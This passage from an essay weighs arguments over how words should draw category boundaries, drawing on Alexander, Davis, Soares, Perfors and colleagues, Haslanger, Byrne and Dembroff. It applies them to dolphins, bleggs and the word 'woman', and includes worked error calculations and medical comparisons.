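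Some critics say that this indulges a delusion. Alexander replies by describing a patient who kept driving home from work to check that her hair dryer was off. Nothing helped until a psychiatrist suggested that she take the hair dryer with her in the car. Some of his colleagues were scandalised, but Alexander thinks a psychiatrist's main duty is to help the patient. The example is a good defence of unorthodox treatment, but it gives weaker support to his claim about words, because having the hair dryer with her gave the patient good evidence that her house was safe, and nobody had to redefine anything.

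Alexander later added a note to clarify that readers should worry about how they define words, because a bad definition can confuse people and leave openings for deceptive rhetoric. He says plausible definitions are usually limited to a few that are "suggested by the territory", and the penalties grow as we move away from them. He thus concedes that a boundary can fit the world better or worse, though he still doesn't think it can be false.

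### A word carries predictions

Zack M. Davis, a programmer who has written a series of essays in reply, thinks the comparison with borders is mistaken. The United States' purchase of Alaska changed who governed the land and had nothing to do with predicting what the land was like. But someone who hears the word "dolphin" can infer fins, lungs and a tail. A word like this works because speaker and listener connect it with the same cluster of traits. If the speaker moves the word's boundary, the listener's inferences become less reliable.

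Like Wentworth, Davis accepts that values affect which categories people need. We group cyanide with hemlock as poisons because we care about human health. But once we decide what we want to predict, the world determines which grouping predicts it well.

He therefore distinguishes between preferring a model for its accuracy on a chosen subject and preferring it for what it contains. A political map can leave out mountains and still be accurate about countries. If a cartographer leaves Mount Everest off a map of mountains because his sister died there, the map will mislead anyone who uses it to find mountains.

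Davis also gives an example with job titles. Suppose that two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a plain title, while the rest have high pay and a grand title. The title then provides 0.92 bits of information about pay, enough to tell whether it is high or low. If employers give grand titles to half of the low-paid workers without changing their pay, the title provides only 0.25 bits. Some of these workers may benefit when they apply for their next job, but everyone who relies on titles to learn about jobs is worse off.

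### The cost of a worse partition

To measure how much a category helps, Davis uses the average squared error:

average squared error = average of (actual value − best guess)²

Suppose someone picks a number from 1 to 8 at random. Our best guess is 4.5, with an average squared error of 5.25. We can then learn either whether the number is odd or even, or whether it is in the lower or upper half. Each answer rules out half of the numbers, so each is worth one bit.

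If a number from 1 to 8 is even, our best guess is 5, which is off by 1 or 3 equally often, so the average squared error is 5. The error is also 5 if the number is odd. If the number is in the lower half, our best guess is 2.5, and the average squared error is only 1.25. The two ways of dividing the numbers give the same amount of information, but dividing them into halves gets us much closer to the right answer.

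Davis (2021), in *calculations for "Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception"*, does the same for an imaginary factory. Each object has scores from 0 to 7 for how blue and how egg-shaped it is, and may contain the metal vanadium. Bleggs, which make up 48% of the objects, score between 5 and 7 on both scales and contain vanadium. Rubes, another 48%, score between 0 and 2 on both and contain none. The remaining 4% are a mixture.

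With these categories, the average squared error over all three traits is 1 for bleggs, 1 for rubes and 10.5 for the mixture. The overall average is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 10.5, or 1.38. Davis then draws an irregular boundary that puts about 19% of the rubes with the bleggs. The first three figures in the table are his, and the last follows from the same data.

| What the listener knows about an object | Average squared error |
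|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.63 |
| Its category, with the original boundary | 1.38 |
| Its category, with the irregular boundary | 4.12 |
| Its category, with the irregular boundary, but the listener assumes the original one | 4.74 |

The supplier might still want the irregular boundary. If the factory pays $2 for each object labelled a blegg and $1 for each one labelled a rube, that boundary raises the average payment from $1.44 to about $1.56. Davis thinks someone who chooses a boundary for a reason like this is partly deceiving the listener. He sees no functional difference between lying some of the time and adopting a category that misclassifies things equally often.

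One reader objected that an openly announced boundary deceives nobody. If a dealer tells customers that by "gold" he means gold bars and certain silver ones, they can allow for it. In the table, announcing the irregular boundary reduces the error from 4.74 to 4.12, but this is still three times the original error, because a listener who hears "blegg" can't tell the bleggs from the added rubes. Most of the added error therefore remains even when the speaker is honest. The speaker deceives listeners only if he relies on their not knowing about the change.

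### Which predictions, and for whom?

Davis's measure depends on which differences count, as Davis accepts. Someone arranging numbered dancers into an odd row and an even row gains nothing from knowing that a dancer's number is in the lower half. In the factory example, the original categories still do better than the irregular ones if we ignore colour, with an error of 0.69 compared with 1.81. But a boundary that looks irregular on one set of traits may be simple on another. For example, "poison" is an irregular category to a chemist but a simple one to a doctor. Anyone who says that a trans-inclusive use of "woman" makes predictions worse therefore has to specify which predictions.

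One critic argued that in most brief encounters, the most useful thing we learn from the word "woman" is how someone would like to be treated, because by the time other facts about her body or personality matter, we usually know her well enough to have learned them directly. This is a good argument about people we meet, but it is weaker for statistics. Someone who reads that a disease affects a certain share of women never meets those women and has only the word to rely on.

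Words also help people coordinate, which requires boundaries that everyone can identify. Many countries treat people as adults from the age of 18, although people mature gradually. Self-identification has a similar advantage because we can find it out by asking, and Davis has acknowledged that it can serve as a natural point of agreement. The drawback is that a simple test may fit the underlying traits less well.

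The same critic pointed out that we use language for more than prediction. If a man called George hates his name and wants to be called Fred, most of us would call him Fred. Davis replied that a name is an arbitrary label. A weather report is equally informative in English and Spanish, but less informative if "sunny" starts to include overcast days. He is right that names and categories work differently, but the example still shows that courtesy can be a good reason to choose a word. Davis doesn't really deny this. He says it might be right to adopt a generous definition of "meat" if doing so could prevent massive animal suffering.

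Davis and Alexander are therefore closer than they seem. Both allow that kindness can justify an unusual boundary. Davis insists that such a boundary reduces accuracy, and that people should admit this loss when they weigh it against the benefits. Alexander also accepts in his note that there are drawbacks, but his original comparison with borders made them hard to see.

### When a word follows a different cluster

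A redefined word may follow a different real pattern instead of cutting across the old one. A reader gave the example of a device that makes everyone in a house see a fire that isn't there. People who care only about how a fireplace looks might call the device a fireplace, while people who need heat would not. Davis did not object to this use of the word, provided that its users argued that the experience is what matters. He objected to calling the device a fireplace just because the manufacturer would otherwise be sad. The reader replied that people may also care about the manufacturer's feelings if he is a friend.

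Davis argues that the manufacturer presumably wants to sell something people want, and relabelling a useless product won't achieve that. He makes a similar argument about transgender people. If medicine could change someone's sex completely, he says, nobody would need to redefine "woman", because the ordinary word would apply. He thinks redefining the word comforts people but hides what they still lack.

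This argument is strong when someone wants a body that medicine can't yet provide. But it doesn't account for how much of what people want may be social. Someone who wants colleagues to treat her as a woman gets at least part of what she wants when they do. People also differ in how much they care about their bodies, how others treat them and what others sincerely believe about them. Only evidence from transgender people could settle how much each of these matters to them.

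### Are dolphins fish?

The clearest case of one word fitting two real patterns is a dispute over whether dolphins are fish. In 2021 Nate Soares, then head of an AI research institute, joked on Twitter about the "staggering" mental gymnastics needed to believe that they aren't. If we define fish by descent, as all the descendants of the most recent common ancestor of everything that is clearly a fish, then dolphins are fish, but so are frogs, birds and humans. Dolphins are also fish if we define fish by how they live, because dolphins have fins and swim in the sea.

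Davis (2021), in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, answered that descent matters even to people with no interest in family trees. Genes affect all of an animal's traits, so close relatives tend to resemble each other in many ways at once. But he accepted that dolphins also resemble fish, because unrelated animals often evolve similar bodies in similar conditions.

| Trait | Typical fish | Typical mammal | Dolphin |
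|---|---|---|---|
| Streamlined body with fins | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lives entirely in water | Yes | No | Yes |
| Breathes with | Gills | Lungs | Lungs |
| Warm-blooded | No | Yes | Yes |
| Feeds its young on milk | No | Yes | Yes |

Someone who knows only that dolphins live in the sea can correctly predict their shape. But anyone who calls them fish and infers that they lay eggs, as about 97% of known fish species do, will be wrong. The mistake is to infer this from the word, and a speaker who uses "fish" only to mean "sea creature" doesn't have to make it.

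Davis was happy for people to use "fish" for all swimming animals as a second sense, which at least one dictionary already lists, but he objected to abolishing the usual sense. English speakers already use "water" in two senses, one that includes ice and one that doesn't, and they ask which is meant when the context leaves doubt.

Soares replied that he had been half joking and largely agreed, but he still found the usual sense of "fish" awkward. He has a point, since a lungfish is more closely related to us than to a herring, yet the word includes both and excludes us. The usual boundary depends on both descent and bodily resemblance, so neither Solomon's rule nor a strict family tree would reproduce it.

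### What cognitive science adds

In *Trans-inclusive gender categories are cognitively natural* (2023), the cognitive scientists Perfors, Piantadosi and Kidd argue that defining "woman" and "man" by sex is neither more objective nor more scientific than defining them by gender. Every strict definition has exceptions, because people may be infertile, have unusual chromosomes or lose parts of their bodies. Most everyday concepts have exceptions too. A tomato doesn't seem like a fruit, and the pope doesn't seem like a bachelor, although he is an unmarried man. In such cases, only convention can settle how to use the word.

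Perfors and colleagues add that people often need to communicate social roles. "Mother" and "father" apply to adoptive parents, and several languages have words for genders other than woman and man. Hardly anyone outside medicine can observe another person's gametes or chromosomes. They say that people who state their gender are communicating a social role and making no claim about gametes. In their view, the feeling that there must be something deeper comes from people's habit of assuming a hidden essence.

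This makes a good case that trans-inclusive words are natural in the sense that humans readily form and use such words. In the natural abstraction hypothesis, "natural" instead refers to patterns in the world. Humans also readily form concepts like "weed", which groups plants by whether people want them there.

A defender of sex-based definitions can reply that exceptions refute an essence of sex but not a cluster of traits. Perfors and colleagues accept fuzzy boundaries for gender, so they can't reject sex-based categories just for having them. Hidden properties can also be useful in daily life. A parent who says that a child has measles is talking about a virus nobody can see, as well as the spots. In the same way, people can use a face or a voice as evidence about the rest of someone's body. Adoptive parents are parents, but "mother" kept its biological sense when it gained a social one,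 so a doctor who asks about diseases on the mother's side usually means the birth mother.

Perfors and colleagues could answer that most conversations aren't with doctors. The objection about doctors doesn't refute their modest claim, that trans-inclusive categories are coherent and useful. Their stronger claim, that these categories are more useful than sex-based ones, depends on what people are using them for. They also say that fighting trans-inclusive language means fighting to deny people civil rights. The wording of a law can affect people's rights, as it did in the British ruling on the Equality Act, but a legislature could also protect transgender people explicitly, whatever "woman" means.

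### Good answers need good questions

The philosopher Haslanger (2015) argues in *Theorizing with a Purpose* that a theory is an answer to a question, and that a good theory answers a legitimate question with the truths that matter to it. Her example is a dog park with a separate area for dogs under 20 pounds, so that bigger dogs don't trample them. The town chose the limit, but each dog's weight is a physical fact, so a social decision can pick out a physical group.

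The rule can also be a poor one. A frail old dog of 22 pounds may need protection more than a boisterous one of 19. Even if every dog is weighed correctly, the town may be mistaken in thinking that weight alone identifies the dogs at risk. Since the rule is meant to protect those dogs, we can check this by observing which ones get hurt.

Haslanger thinks the word "male" could refer to several real groups of people:

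- those with XY chromosomes
- those who produce small gametes
- those with the bodily traits associated with men
- those who believe they are male
- those whom others believe to be male
- those who function socially as male.

A theorist has to decide which group suits the question, and an infertility specialist and an intersex teenager may reasonably decide differently. Haslanger denies that this makes every choice acceptable. Her list also shows an ambiguity in the account by Perfors and colleagues, who treat identities and social roles together, even though someone who has never told anyone that she is a woman has the identity without the role.

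A critic could reply to Haslanger, as to Richardson's contextualism, that one developmental process links the bodily groups. A theorist who picks one group leaves out that link, which is the answer to a legitimate question. Haslanger can accept this and still say that the link doesn't determine which group to use when the groups don't coincide.

It is harder to say who decides whether a question is legitimate, and people who disagree about the word "woman" are likely to disagree about that too. But it is easier to argue productively about a question than about a word, because we can test a question's assumptions. For example, someone who asks how to keep a race fair by separating men from women assumes that one group has an advantage over the other.

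### Is "woman" a biological category?

In "Are Women Adult Human Females?" (2020), the philosopher Alex Byrne argues that women are adult human females, and that the category is biological and not social. Dembroff (2020) lists Byrne's reasons in *Escaping the natural attitude about gender*, including the dictionary definition, the likelihood that English would have a word for adult human females, and the parallel with "girl", which people apply to a baby who has no social role yet. Byrne also thinks that if females ran the government and males stayed at home with the children, we would say that women were in charge.

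This last case challenges anyone who defines women by a traditional role. One of Davis's readers recalled that in Britain in the 1950s and 1960s, people thought a man who stayed at home with the children was very unusual, but they didn't call him a woman. They coined the word "househusband". A defender of social definitions could reply that being a woman is a matter of how others regard and treat someone, not of doing particular jobs.

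Dembroff objects that Byrne assumes "woman" has a single meaning that matters to philosophy. Other philosophers have argued that the word has several related meanings, or that its meaning varies with context. Newspapers and many communities use it to include trans women. Byrne calls his preferred sense the standard one, but Dembroff thinks he selects examples that fit it and dismisses the rest. Dembroff also doubts that we can infer what a category is from how people use a word.

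The word "adult" raises another objection. If adulthood is purely biological, the most plausible test is sexual maturity, but few people would call a physically mature 13-year-old a woman. Even on Byrne's definition, then, part of the boundary seems to be social.

Byrne's best defence is that a word with several meanings can still have a biological one. Dembroff accepts that in some contexts, gender terms have meanings that involve physical features. Byrne could give up the claim that "woman" has a single meaning and still say that one of its common meanings is "adult human female", a category that is important for biology and medicine. That weaker claim is very plausible, and it is compatible with Dembroff's because the same word can also have a trans-inclusive meaning. We can't infer how anyone should be treated from either meaning.

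### Facts about bodies, and choices about words

Many arguments about words begin when something new matches an old category in some ways but not others, as plant-based burgers do with meat. Medical transition creates such cases for the category of sex. It changes bodies, so a description that fitted someone before treatment may not fit afterwards. The table shows what is usual for a trans woman who went through male puberty and has since spent several years taking oestrogen and having treatment to lower her testosterone.

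| Trait | Usually closer to |
|---|---|
| Chromosomes | Typical male |
| Height and skeleton | Typical male |
| Prostate | Typical male, though often smaller |
| Levels of sex hormones | Typical female |
| Breast tissue | Typical female |
| Muscle | In between |
| Eggs and uterus | Typical male, since she has neither |

Trans men who take testosterone usually grow facial hair and more muscle, and their voices deepen. They keep their ovaries and uterus unless surgeons remove them, and some become pregnant. Starting treatment before puberty ends changes more traits. People who have no treatment keep the bodily traits typical of their sex at birth. Asking about both self-identification and treatment therefore tells us much more about someone's body than asking about self-identification alone.

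The medical facts about a patient stay the same whatever "woman" means. A hospital that records a trans woman only as female may overlook her prostate, and one that records her only as male may fail to offer her breast screening. It can avoid both mistakes by recording her sex at birth, her gender and any relevant treatment, which takes a few more questions but doesn't require the staff to agree on what "woman" means.

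How much a trans-inclusive boundary reduces accuracy depends on the trait and on the share of trans women among the people it classes as women. Suppose the share is 1 in 200 and trans women are on average 13 centimetres taller than the other women. Including them raises the average height by less than a millimetre. If the share is 1 in 5, the average rises by 2.6 centimetres. Even when the share is small, the effect can be large for traits that are otherwise very rare or absent. For example, nearly all cases of prostate cancer among women would be in trans women.

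Different boundaries also burden different people. If "woman" includes trans women, someone who wants to talk about female bodies has to use a longer phrase, and some listeners will draw the wrong inference. If it excludes them, trans women hear a classification that many find distressing, sometimes in situations where their sex at birth is irrelevant. We can measure the prediction errors, but we can't use a squared-error formula to decide how many are worth accepting to spare someone distress.

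Alexander supports separate terms for chromosomes, anatomy and gender because they make speech more precise. Davis wants speakers to be free to say which sense of "woman" they mean without anyone accusing them of causing harm. These proposals are compatible, but they leave open which sense should have the short, familiar word and which should need a qualifier. People fight over this even with food. In the nineteenth century, American dairy farmers pushed for laws requiring manufacturers to dye margarine pink so nobody could mistake it for butter.
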